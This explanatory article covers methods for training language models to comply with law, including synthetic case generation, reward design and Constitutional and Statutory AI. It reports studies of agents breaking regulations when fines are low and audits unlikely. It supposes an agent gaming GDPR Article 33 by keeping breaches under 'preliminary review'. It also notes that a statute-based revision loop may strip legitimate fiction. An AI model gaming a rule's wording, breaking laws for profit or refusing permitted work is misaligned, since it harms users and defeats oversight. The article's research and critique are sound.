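# Turning legal and regulatory text into training targets for language models

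## How legal rules are written and how language models are trained

Turning legal text into training targets means converting statutes, regulations or company policies into material that trains a large language model to comply with them. A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large collections of text, that generates text by predicting what comes next. A training target is what training rewards the model for reproducing: a label, an example answer, the better of two answers, or a score. The practice matters more now that companies use models as agents that send emails, buy supplies and file forms, because laws cover most of those actions.

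Computers applied legal rules long before language models existed. Programmers have written tax and benefit rules as executable code, with tools such as Catala and OpenFisca, and logicians have built compliance checkers using deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. In both cases the rule is written out explicitly, so a person can read and correct it. Training a model on a rule does not produce an explicit version of it, which causes most of the practical differences between the approaches.

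### The parts of a legal rule

A legal rule attaches a consequence to a set of facts. Its conditions describe the facts, and the consequence is usually a duty, a prohibition or a permission. Definitions fix what the terms mean, exceptions remove the consequence in some cases, cross-references incorporate other provisions, and a sanction sets the penalty for breaking the rule. Drafters rarely put all of these parts in one place, and the definitions are often many pages away.

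Article 33(1) of the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, comes close. It governs what an organisation must do after a leak or loss of personal data, and it has only two sentences. In *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the official text as the EU first adopted it, the parts are these:

| Part | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
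| Condition | "In the case of a personal data breach" | Brings the rule into play |
| Who must act | "the controller" | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data |
| Duty | "shall … notify" | Makes notification compulsory |
| Cross-reference | "competent in accordance with Article 55" | Identifies the right supervisory authority |
| Time limit | "without undue delay" and, "where feasible, not later than 72 hours" | Combines a general demand for speed with a number |
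| Start of the clock | "after having become aware of it" | Ties the 72 hours to the controller's knowledge |
| Exception | "unless the personal data breach is unlikely to result in a risk" | Lifts the duty where people's rights and freedoms are not in danger |
| Follow-up duty | "accompanied by reasons for the delay" | Applies to any notification after 72 hours |

The definition of a breach and the penalty for violating the rule are in other articles. The commentary entry *Article 33 Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* refers to Article 4(12) for the definition and Article 83(4)(a) for the fines. These can reach 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

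Some of the drafting is easy to misread. A controller that could have notified on the first day but waited until the third may have delayed unduly, even though it met the 72-hour limit. A later notification doesn't always break the rule, because the limit applies only "where feasible", but it must always include reasons. The exception contains a double negative. The controller must notify unless a risk is unlikely, so a controller that cannot tell whether a risk is unlikely will normally have to notify. Even when the exception applies, Article 33(5) requires the controller to document the breach.

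Lawyers distinguish precise rules from broad standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a precise rule because the legislature has decided in advance what is allowed, and a camera can check whether a driver complied. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, and whoever judges the case decides afterwards what it required. Precise rules are easy to apply, but they prohibit some harmless conduct and permit some that is harmful. Standards fit individual cases better but leave people unsure beforehand whether their conduct is legal. Legislatures and courts still use standards constantly, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call reasonableness standards pervasive in the law.

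Article 33(1) combines a precise rule, the 72-hour limit, with standards such as "undue delay", "feasible" and "unlikely to result in a risk". Even "aware", which looks like a plain matter of fact, needs interpretation. A company might become aware when a night-shift engineer notices an odd log entry, or two days later, when the security team confirms that data left the company's systems. Once someone decides which moment counts, the deadline is easy to calculate. Words like these have open texture, meaning that their definitions do not settle every case.

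### What training does to a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word across a huge body of text. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains that training adjusts the model's parameters, which are numerical weights, to reduce its prediction errors. A good deal of the pre-training text is law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list case law, legislation and treatises among the contents of pre-training collections, so a model has probably been trained on Article 33(1) many times before anybody tries to make the model comply with it. Training for compliance happens in post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model behaves. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement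 learning with verifiable rewards.

In a simple example of the targets, a clinic discovers on Monday morning that someone has just stolen a laptop full of unencrypted patient records, and asks a model what the clinic has to do.

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the method as training on pairs of prompts and responses, still by next-word prediction. In the clinic example, the training target is a complete reply that tells the clinic to notify the data protection authority without undue delay, by Thursday morning if feasible, because strangers may now be able to read the patients' records. Training makes each word of that reply more probable given the words before it. It treats the reply's courteous opening in much the same way as "Thursday", because both are words to predict.

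Preference training needs two replies and a judgement about which is better. If one reply gives the Thursday deadline and the other advises the clinic to wait until the police have finished, the trainer marks the first as preferred, and it becomes the training target. Türkoğlu describes two ways of using such pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict people's preferences and then scores new replies from the language model. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model, and limits how far it drifts from a fixed reference copy. Both methods rely on relative judgements, so one reply is still preferred even if both get the deadline wrong. Lambert also regards preference training as largely about style and tastes that are hard to quantify, which makes it a less obvious way to teach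 a notification deadline.

Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model produces its own replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With verifiable rewards, the scorer is a deterministic program. For the clinic, it could check which day the reply names and give 1 for Thursday and 0 for anything else, and that score is the training target. The method can work very well where a program can check the answer. Türkoğlu recounts how rewards for correct answers and proper format raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

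No simple program can check whether a risk is "unlikely", so trainers have turned to rubrics for such questions. A rubric is a list of criteria that another language model scores one by one, and the scores are then combined into a single number. A rubric for the clinic might cover whether the reply counts from the moment of awareness and whether it weighs the harm to patients. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) identifies a strong dependence on the quality of the verifier as a drawback of this approach.

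During training, the model receives only examples and scores. Training adjusts a vast number of weights that the model also uses for recipes and computer code. It does not store Article 33(1) as a separate rule with a condition, a duty and an exception, so nobody can open the model, find the 72 and change it to another number. The targets also do not determine a single rule. If the theft and its discovery fall on the same day in every training example, the examples fit both "72 hours after becoming aware" and "72 hours after the theft", and the trained model may apply either. The trainer would find out which only by testing a case in which the dates differ. A developer can instead put the text of the article into the prompt when the model has to decide. The model then reads the rule at run time, and its weights do not change.

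### Why people want models trained on law

Somebody has to choose what the targets reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early and influential use of preference training, about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers made that choice, according to Türkoğlu. Developers have since added written policies, which they call constitutions or model specifications. Kolt and colleagues object that private companies write these documents, often with little public input or scrutiny, and propose drawing on law as well. They call this legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods.

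Kolt and colleagues base their argument mainly on democratic legitimacy. Legislators, at least ideally, make rules by procedures that the public can watch, influence and reverse, whereas companies set policies for their chatbots without any comparable procedure. They also point to the detail of law. A specification may tell a model to uphold fairness and add a few short scenarios, but law has regulations, precedents and separate duties for directors, trustees and officials. Much of that detail comes from people taking disagreements about a rule to court, where each ruling settles a little more of what the rule means. Kolt and colleagues propose law as a lower bound on conduct, to which other forms of alignment can add.

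In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that an agent that faithfully does what its user wants will also break the law when the user wants that. They call such agents "AI henchmen". A developer could give the agent ethical values that override the user's wishes, but would then have to decide whose values to use. They cite the uproar in early 2024 over Google's Gemini, which produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers of 1943 after an attempt to make its images more varied. They argue that law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values in a republic. Nearly everyone recognises the sources of law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning, while ethics has no equivalent. They do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly, and they are unsure which laws should count. They think the case for law-following is strongest where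 agents exercise government power.

Neither paper quite argues for training a model on Article 33(1). O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish their proposal from hard-coding particular commands. They envisage agents that find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. The legitimacy they appeal to belongs to the enacted text and the courts that interpret it. A training target is a separate document that an engineer or another model writes, and no parliament votes on it. It shares the law's legitimacy only as far as it is faithful to the law, so the political case for legal alignment depends on the technical question of how faithfully legal text can be converted into training targets.

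Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a more basic doubt about whether a model should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Training on the letter is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once somebody optimises for it. A capable agent may find a way to satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. Under Article 33(1), an agent running a company's security desk could keep every incident under "preliminary review", so that the company never quite becomes aware of a breach and the 72 hours never start. Training on the spirit would rule this out, but the model would then have to infer what the rule is for, which takes moral and social judgement. Hernandez Delgado argues that law alignment then becomes value alignment again, with the same disagreements that supporters of law alignment hoped to escape.

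The dilemma is real, though "collapses" seems too strong. Judges routinely read rules in light of their purpose without deciding ethics from scratch. The purpose of Article 33(1) is fairly narrow, and precedent, regulators' guidance and the possibility of appeal limit how far a reading can stray. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a law-following agent needs some ethical reasoning just to understand what the law is. The objection is right that trainers cannot avoid interpretation. Whoever writes the verdict for the security-desk case has chosen a reading, and training pushes the model towards it whether or not a court would agree.

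### Answering legal questions and behaving lawfully

A model that knows the law well can still break it. Models' legal knowledge has improved quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues report in the workshop proceedings that GPT-3.5's best grade in law school exams in 2022 was a B, and that by 2025 OpenAI's later model o3 had earned several A+ grades. Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal evaluations measure this sort of skill, while few measure whether an agent complies with the law while doing some other task.

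*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant, with an environmental regulation in the prompt. Suppliers with the relevant certificate charged at least $5,200, and the cheapest supplier without it charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the prompt also included a $2,400 fine and a statement that an audit was unlikely, compliance fell to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4. Across the whole experiment, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, depending on the model. The model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96 percent of more than 6,000 violations, so ignorance of the rule does not explain them.

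Other agents sometimes fail to check whether a rule applies. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had agents choose pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a pool that was half public domain and half copyrighted, with the copyright notice in each file's metadata. When the request did not mention copyright, Claude 4.5 Opus picked a restricted picture in about 38 percent of runs. An instruction to respect intellectual property reduced that to about 11 percent. The researchers reviewed 100 violations by three models, and in roughly 45 percent of them the agent had never opened the metadata. Human participants picked restricted pictures at a similar rate without a reminder, 36 percent, but almost never did so with one.

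Larger models do not clearly follow the law more often. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents' actions comply with EU law. Among three Qwen models, the one with 32 billion parameters had a legality rate of 45.1 percent, lower than the 52.7 percent for the one with 8 billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.3 percent.

All of these models are older than the best systems of late 2026, and the percentages may well have changed. The gap still matters for choosing a training target. A reply to the clinic's question trains a model to answer such questions. Sending the notification as an agent on a company's security desk, when a manager wants it held back until after the quarterly results, is a different behavior, and a training set of only questions and answers contains no example of it.

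## Turning a statute into labelled cases

Most attempts to turn a statute into training targets produce only questions and answers. A language model writes short stories about people who obey or break the law, each story gets a verdict, and training rewards another model for giving the same verdict. Each story is a rule-derived case because it illustrates a single provision.

*Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the GDPR and to the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The trained model is called Compliance Reasoner. The pipeline needs little human work once the text of the law is in a file. The paper includes its prompts, so a reader can follow what happens to the law at each step.

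### From provisions to stories

Laws are divided into chapters, articles, paragraphs and points. Hu and colleagues store each law as a tree, with its title as the root and its smallest provisions as the leaves. A program follows every path from the root to a leaf and joins the text along the way into one passage, called a seed. The seed for Article 33(1) of the GDPR would contain the regulation's name, the headings above the article, and the paragraph's two sentences.

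They gave each seed to DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese large language model, and asked for one "prohibited" case and one "permitted" case. They instructed it to include the parties, facts, legal issues, arguments and jurisdiction, but not to reveal in the facts whether the conduct complied. The AI Act yielded 1,684 cases from 842 seeds, and the GDPR yielded 1,012 from 506.

One of the printed seeds comes from Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding someone suspected of a serious crime. In DeepSeek's story, the German Federal Police run such a system at Berlin's central station to catch a suspected human trafficker. A judicial authority has approved its use for 48 hours, and the system deletes the data of everyone who does not match.

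The method is recent, and much of the work on it comes from one group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write 309 cases from the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American law on health information. It tested the trained models on 107 real court cases, where Llama 2 13B's share of correct verdicts rose from 65.42 to 76.64 percent. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then assembled a larger collection covering HIPAA, the GDPR and the AI Act, which *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used for reinforcement learning. For Compliance Reasoner, the group wanted situations involving AI systems instead of courtroom disputes, so it had all the cases newly written.

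### The reward

A random half of the cases went into training and the other half into testing. Training started with supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek wrote a step-by-step explanation of the verdict, or reasoning trace, for each training case, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate these traces. This method is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning followed. For each case a program scored five answers from the model, and training favoured those above the group's average. The score was

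R = R_format × (R_comply + α), with α = 1/9.

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout, with the reasoning first and the verdict in a box at the end, and 0 otherwise. R_comply is 1 if the verdict matches the label. An answer therefore scores 10/9 if its layout and verdict are both right, 1/9 if only its layout is right, and 0 if its layout is wrong, whatever the verdict. When all five answers have the right layout, α adds the same amount to each and cancels out when the program subtracts the average, so any remaining differences in score come from the verdicts.

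The formula does not depend on the cited article or the reasoning. Suppose a company reports a serious data leak two weeks late. One answer cites Article 33(1), which sets a limit of 72 hours where feasible. Another cites a made-up ten-day limit in Article 50. Both conclude "prohibited" and earn 10/9. In their formal definition of the task, Hu and colleagues also require the reasoning to identify the relevant norms and apply them correctly, but they left this condition out of the reward.

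In GoldCoin, Llama 2 13B gave the right verdict in 76.64 percent of the court cases after training but named the right HIPAA provision in only 53.27 percent. It therefore gave the right verdict but named the wrong provision in at least 25 of the 107 cases, even though Fan and colleagues had included the provision in the example answers. A reward that ignores the provision provides less training signal for naming it correctly.

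Compliance Reasoner may have the same problem. Hu and colleagues used it to assign prompts from four existing safety datasets to chapters of the AI Act. It put most of the prompts in Chapter II, on prohibited practices, or in Chapter XIII, which they describe as the chapter on penalties. Chapter XIII contains the final provisions, including amendments to older regulations on aviation and vehicles. Whether they meant the penalties or the final provisions, a developer could not learn from that chapter which requests an AI system should refuse.

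The accuracy figures did improve:

| Share of verdicts matching the label (%) | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 56.41 | 65.42 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 63.66 | 75.69 |
| After reinforcement learning | 66.86 | 77.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, which wrote the cases | 59.03 | 64.03 |

Guessing would score about 50 percent because the two verdicts are equally common. Most of the gain came from imitating DeepSeek's traces, and reinforcement learning added 3.2 points on the AI Act and 1.6 on the GDPR.

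It is harder to say how much law the model learned. On its own test cases, Context Reasoner scored 84.33 percent for the AI Act and 92.19 percent for the GDPR. When Hu and colleagues ran a version of it on the new cases, which cover the same two laws, it scored 57.24 percent for the AI Act and 62.85 percent for the GDPR.

Some of the drop probably comes from the change of subject, from court disputes to AI systems. In the older collection, a model could also get many answers right just by telling privacy policies from accounts of court cases. The 2,462 "prohibited" GDPR cases came from real court cases, while the 675 "permitted" ones were technology companies' privacy policies and invented vignettes. A model that always answered "prohibited" would have been right 78 percent of the time.

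### What a path leaves out

A path contains the text above a provision in the tree, but not the neighbouring paragraphs or other articles, where many of the conditions are.

In the Berlin case, the exception for finding suspects is nested under the ban, so the path includes it, and DeepSeek built the story around it. But the path leaves out other paragraphs of Article 5. These require the police to complete an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and to register the system, with some latitude on registration in urgent cases, and they let each member state decide whether to allow such use at all. The story mentions none of these rules. It does mention a judicial authorisation, which another omitted paragraph requires, so DeepSeek may have learned part of the article in pre-training. The case counts as an example of lawful conduct, even though a lawyer could not tell from the facts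 given whether the police acted legally.

Article 33(1) loses less because its exception is in the same sentence as the duty. Its path still lacks the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12) and the rules on which authority to notify. Article 55 supplies only some of those rules. When a breach affects several countries, the notification goes to a lead authority, according to *Guidelines 9/2022* from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The path also omits the next paragraph, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. That paragraph requires a processor, a firm that handles data on a controller's behalf, to notify the controller and not the regulator.

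Fan and colleagues recorded HIPAA's cross-references as links between provisions, but their cases did not use the links. They list this as a limitation because real disputes often depend on several norms at once.

The method also has trouble with provisions that nobody can break, such as definitions, which neither permit nor prohibit anything. GoldCoin discarded definitions, exceptions and general requirements before any cases were written, which avoided the problem but removed much of what limits a rule. Compliance Reasoner kept every path. Its accuracy figures for each chapter imply that 320 of the 842 AI Act test cases come from Chapter I, which consists mostly of the Act's scope and definitions. Only 67 come from Chapter III, which contains most of the duties for high-risk systems. For the GDPR, 162 of 506 come from the two chapters on supervisory authorities and their cooperation, and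 29 from the chapter that includes Article 33.

So DeepSeek had to write hundreds of "prohibited" stories about definitions. The earlier AI Act tree in PrivaCI-Bench also had 842 nodes, and Li and colleagues classed only 430 of them as permitting or prohibiting something. If Compliance Reasoner reused that tree, as the matching number suggests, about half its seeds neither permit nor prohibit anything. Someone could have removed most of them by reading the statute for an afternoon.

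### Who decides the verdict

DeepSeek received the verdict before it wrote the facts, whereas a judge or an annotator normally looks at the facts before deciding. The label therefore records the intended verdict. If DeepSeek mistakenly includes a violation in a "permitted" story, the label stays "permitted", and training penalises any model that identifies the violation.

The reasoning traces have the same weakness. The prompt for them states the verdict and asks DeepSeek to investigate why it holds, which doesn't allow for a different verdict. DeepSeek will usually find some justification, and Qwen3-8B then learns to produce similar ones.

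Human reviewers could have caught wrong labels. For GoldCoin, two experts reviewed the synthetic cases and judged the verdict correct in 99.03 percent of them. For Compliance Reasoner, three PhD students specialising in computational linguistics and law rated 50 samples per law for alignment with the legal norms, coherence and relevance to AI safety. The averages all exceeded 95 percent. The students did not rate whether the verdict was correct, although a glaring mistake might have lowered the alignment score. They also disagreed about the alignment of the AI Act cases, which one student scored at 88.4 percent and the other two at 99.2.

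The best evidence that something is wrong is that when DeepSeek was given the stories without the intended verdicts, its answers matched its own labels in only 59 percent of the AI Act cases and 64 percent of the GDPR cases. Perhaps the cases are hard, and a stronger model from 2026 would do much better. Or perhaps many of the stories don't contain enough facts to settle the verdict. To find out, several lawyers would have to label a sample without seeing the intended verdicts, and Hu and colleagues don't report doing this.

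Compliance Reasoner's lead over DeepSeek has the same ambiguity. It may have learned law that DeepSeek failed to apply, but it may also have learned how DeepSeek writes when asked for lawful conduct. The Berlin story includes bias testing and independent observers, neither of which the seed requires. A model could do fairly well by answering "permitted" whenever an organisation sounds careful.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) give one case the wrong label in *LegiLM*. They trained a model on GDPR fines and, since fines are nearly always for violations, had ChatGPT write lawful counterparts. In one real case, a Spanish company extended a contract without the customer's consent. In ChatGPT's counterpart, the company renewed the consent automatically because the customer had not opted out, and this is labelled compliant. But Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as requiring a statement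 or a clear affirmative action, and failing to opt out is neither. Training on this pair teaches the model that silence counts as consent. Checking the label against the definition would have caught the mistake.

### Article 33(1) as two training cases

Under this recipe, Article 33(1) becomes two stories. They might look like this:

*Prohibited.* On 2 March an online pharmacy in Lyon confirms that an intruder has copied the prescriptions of 40,000 customers. The managers wait for a consultant's report and notify the French data protection authority on 16 March, without explaining the delay.

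*Permitted.* A hotel chain in Vienna discovers at 10 a.m. on a Monday that an employee has emailed 300 guests' passport numbers to a stranger. It notifies the Austrian data protection authority at 4 p.m. on Tuesday.

Both verdicts are right, and the stories are no worse than the printed examples. Yet a model that had only these two cases to learn from would know very little about the article:

| Part of Article 33(1) | What is left of it |
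|---|---|
| Personal data breach | Two obvious breaches, and no help with doubtful ones |
| The controller | Both companies are controllers, but nothing shows that a processor has a different duty |
| Duty to notify | Implied, since both companies notify and neither stays silent |
| Authority competent under Article 55 | A national authority in each story, without the rule for choosing it |
| Without undue delay, 72 hours where feasible | Sooner is better; any limit between 30 hours and 14 days fits |
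| Having become aware | A clear moment of discovery in both stories, so nothing to interpret |
| Exception where a risk is unlikely | Nothing |
| Reasons for a late notification | Unclear, because the pharmacy was late and also gave no reasons |

A real model would already know the 72-hour limit from pre-training, but then the conversion has contributed almost nothing.

Better stories would only partly help, because one "permitted" case cannot cover every lawful response. The case could instead involve a stolen laptop with strong encryption, where the company rightly decides that a risk is unlikely and does not notify. That would cover the exception, but the pair would then contain no timely notification. A company may also lawfully notify after 72 hours, with reasons, when an earlier notification was not feasible. More cases per provision could cover all three responses, but somebody would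 have to work out which distinctions matter, and the tree does not identify them.

The labels are a separate difficulty because "permitted" covers both the hotel chain, which did what the law required, and the owner of the encrypted laptop, which was free to say nothing. A model trained on that word does not learn the difference between a duty and a choice. Twenty hours after discovering its breach, the pharmacy has not yet missed the 72-hour limit, but if that moment is labelled "permitted", the model may also learn that the pharmacy need not do anything. Article 33(1) imposes a procedural duty, so the model needs to learn the next step at hour twenty, which neither label specifies.

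There is also no label for cases that the facts leave open. If a story mentions a stolen laptop but not whether the disk was encrypted, a lawyer would ask, but the model has to choose one of two words. PrivaCI-Bench and Context Reasoner had a third label, "not applicable", and *ContextLens* (2026) keeps it for 211 of its 600 AI Act test cases. But "not applicable" means that the law does not cover the situation, so it is the wrong label for a laptop theft that the GDPR plainly covers and whose risk nobody can yet assess. In *ContextLens*, a model answers separate questions about a case and fixed rules combine the answers into a verdict, which at least makes it possible to see where a verdict went wrong.

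Finally, a random split can put the pharmacy case in training and the hotel chain case in testing. An even random split separates about half of all pairs, so about half the test cases have their counterpart in the training set. Training on the pharmacy case may help the model with the hotel chain case, because both concern the same provision, or mislead it, because the facts are similar but the verdicts are opposite. Either way, the test does not measure how the model handles provisions it has never trained on. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split would fix this without any drawback.

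### Cases that a search agent finds

One remedy for invented verdicts is to use cases that an authority has already decided. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) takes some of its test labels directly from a regulator's rulings, which GPT-5 first condenses into short descriptions. It also scores compliance article by article, so a correct verdict that relies on the wrong provision is less likely to pass.

In *OmniCompliance-100K*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tried to collect real cases on a far larger scale. They divided 74 laws and company policies into 12,985 rules and used a search agent built on Grok-4.1 to look for examples of each on the web. It returned 106,009 cases, of which 65,624 count as prohibited and 40,385 as permitted. They mainly wanted to avoid synthetic data, which they regard as too uniform to prepare models for real situations.

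The number of cases the agent found for each law reflects its search prompt and is a poor measure of how often the law has been enforced. The prompt instructed the agent to find 8 to 10 examples, and to find "closely analogous ones" if nothing matched exactly. For the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and led to a great many fines, the agent found 6,065 cases for 667 rules, or about nine per rule. It also found about nine per rule for SB 53, California's law on transparency for the most advanced AI models (1,501 cases for 166 rules), even though that law took effect only on 1 January 2026 and the dataset appeared that March.

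The printed sample for SB 53 shows what an analogy can look like. The rule is a legislative finding, which explains why the legislature thinks AI developers should report more but imposes no duty on anybody. The case, labelled "VIOLATES", is the brief documentation that the French company Mistral published with its Mixtral model in late 2023, almost two years before the governor signed the law.

Two more of the six printed samples have similar problems. One labels ROBORDER, a European research project on border surveillance that ran from 2017 to 2020, as complying with Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, which did not exist at the time. Its rule text also stops just before the word "unless", omitting the exceptions in the Berlin seed. In the third sample, the rule is a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of a 2024 directive, about how quickly national financial intelligence units should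 answer each other's requests. The sample labels the Dutch bank ING as violating it, based on a 2018 settlement. ING is not a financial intelligence unit, and recitals do not create obligations of their own.

Other samples are better. In one, Chinese regulators fined a Tencent subsidiary for collecting data that its reading app did not need, and the rule attached to the case prohibits this. Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate across 106,009 cases, but the researchers chose these six as illustrations, and half of them apply a rule to something it could not have governed.

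The Mixtral documentation is real in the sense that Mistral published it, but a legal label is real only if someone with authority has applied the rule to the facts. For SB 53 there had hardly been time for that to happen. A "real" SB 53 case is therefore a true event plus a language model's opinion of how a later law would have treated it, and that opinion is as synthetic as DeepSeek's verdicts. It may even be more misleading, because a reader who sees a company's name and a date will tend to assume that somebody ruled on the matter.

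The quality check would not detect this. Three PhD students rated the relevance of 2,220 pairs of rules and cases on a three-point scale, giving an average of 91.77 percent overall and 92.22 percent for SB 53. Mistral's thin documentation is clearly relevant to a passage about thin documentation, so the pair could get full marks even if the verdict were meaningless.

Hu and colleagues also tested existing models on the collection. Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 88.62 percent on a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight, ahead of Grok-4.1 at 85.60. It is odd that such a small model beat the one that collected the cases, but the test prompt may explain it. As printed, the prompt contains the background of the case but not the rule, so the models had to infer the verdict from the description. Some descriptions give the verdict away despite an instruction to keep the wording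 neutral. The ROBORDER text mentions strict ethical guidelines, and the ING text mentions answers that took longer than the standard time limits. If such clues are common, a model trained on these cases could learn to recognise a disapproving tone.

The search method should work much better for Article 33(1) than for SB 53, because regulators have decided many breach cases, and Hu and colleagues found that the cases their agent collected for most other GDPR articles also tended to involve Article 33. Real decisions contain details that an invented pharmacy case lacks, such as arguments over when a company became aware of a breach. But published decisions are one-sided. A company that correctly decides a risk is unlikely writes a note for its own files, as Article 33(5) requires, and nobody publishes a ruling about it. All 2,462 of the real GDPR cases in PrivaCI-Bench were violations. A training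 set built from published decisions would contain many late notifications but almost no examples of the exception, so someone would still have to invent those.

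## Training on the text of a statute or company policy

Compliance Reasoner learned the GDPR only through DeepSeek's stories, verdicts and explanations. Other methods use the rule's wording in training. A trainer can have a model correct its answers against the text or write reasoning that cites it, or can train the model on documents about the text.

### Correcting answers against a written rule

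Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the correcting method as Constitutional AI. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make an assistant harmless without paying people to label harmful answers. Instead of the usual tens of thousands of labels, they wrote about ten principles, which they called a constitution.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asks it how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. A prewritten instruction then tells the model to list the ways its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", and another tells it to rewrite the answer without them. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions legal trouble. The model repeats the critique and rewrite several times, each time with instructions for a principle drawn at random,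 and the last version becomes the training target for supervised fine-tuning.

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. The reward model learns from these choices and from human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that Anthropic had trained on human labels for harmfulness.

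Bai and colleagues argued that people can read and debate a short list of principles, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. That is an advantage, but the fine-tuning examples pair each question, such as the one about wifi, with the final answer and leave out the critique and the principle behind it. The model still has to infer the rule from examples, as it did with labelled cases. The principles also had no particular authority. Bai and colleagues chose them in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger group should rewrite them.

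*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the home-made principles with 14 hand-picked articles of the French Penal Code, grouped under five themes: discrimination, disclosure of confidential information, violence, fraud, and abuse of vulnerable people. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns each prompt to one or more themes. The model under test answers the prompt, receives the articles for the assigned themes, criticises its answer against them, and rewrites it once.

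They tried this on 1,000 adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. GPT-5 judged the answers:

| Harmful answers (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mistral 7B | Qwen 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62.3 | 80.6 | 57.3 |
| After Constitutional AI | 14.5 | 29.5 | 14.9 |
| After Statutory AI | 3.6 | 21.8 | 5.0 |

In this experiment, Delage and colleagues used only Constitutional AI's loop of critique and revision, which they ran four times per prompt. Statutory AI needed one round and took less than half as long. Neither method changed the model's weights. Statutory AI corrects answers as the model gives them, which provides a way to produce training targets from a statute, but Delage and colleagues leave fine-tuning on the corrected answers to future work.

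It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the law. The critique is supposed to check whether the answer could lead to a violation of any of the articles, "even minimally", and the revision is supposed to exclude anything that might encourage harmful, unethical or illegal acts, "even in a fictional or creative context". The articles are much narrower. Article 226-13, for example, punishes people who disclose confidential information they received through their position or profession. A novelist who asks for a scene in which a fictional doctor gossips about a patient has not disclosed anyone's secrets, but the revision would probably still remove the gossip.

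The Constitutional AI runs used the original method's prompts, without these instructions, so the drop from 14.5 to 3.6 percent could come from the Penal Code, the stricter wording around it, or both. A run with the same instructions and no articles would separate the two effects. Delage and colleagues leave open whether the full articles are necessary and mention only preliminary evidence that they help.

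The test has other weaknesses. It scored only prompts that fitted one of the five themes, so it couldn't show any benefit from the broader principles of Constitutional AI. There are no reported results for harmless requests, so we can't tell how often the method refuses legitimate ones. The judges were supposed to mark down safe answers that had become useless, but apparently this never decided a result, since the shares of successful and harmful answers add up to exactly 100 percent for every model and both judges.

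Choosing articles by hand left the same kind of gaps as the tree of provisions. For discrimination, the model receives only Article 225-1, which defines the term. Article 225-2 makes discrimination an offence in particular situations, such as refusing to hire someone or to serve a customer, and Article 225-3 lists exceptions. A model with only the definition in its prompt may treat every distinction between people as a crime.

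Suppose the same instructions were applied to Article 33(1), and the clinic's stolen laptop had strong encryption. The model answers that the clinic need not notify anyone because a risk is unlikely. It then checks whether that answer could lead to a violation, even minimally. Someone may have left the password with the laptop, so the model would revise its answer and recommend notification. A training set full of such revisions would teach the model Article 33(1) without its exception, even though every prompt included the exception.

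### Reasoning with the policy in view

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes up for the principles missing from Constitutional AI's examples by training on reasoning that cites the policy.

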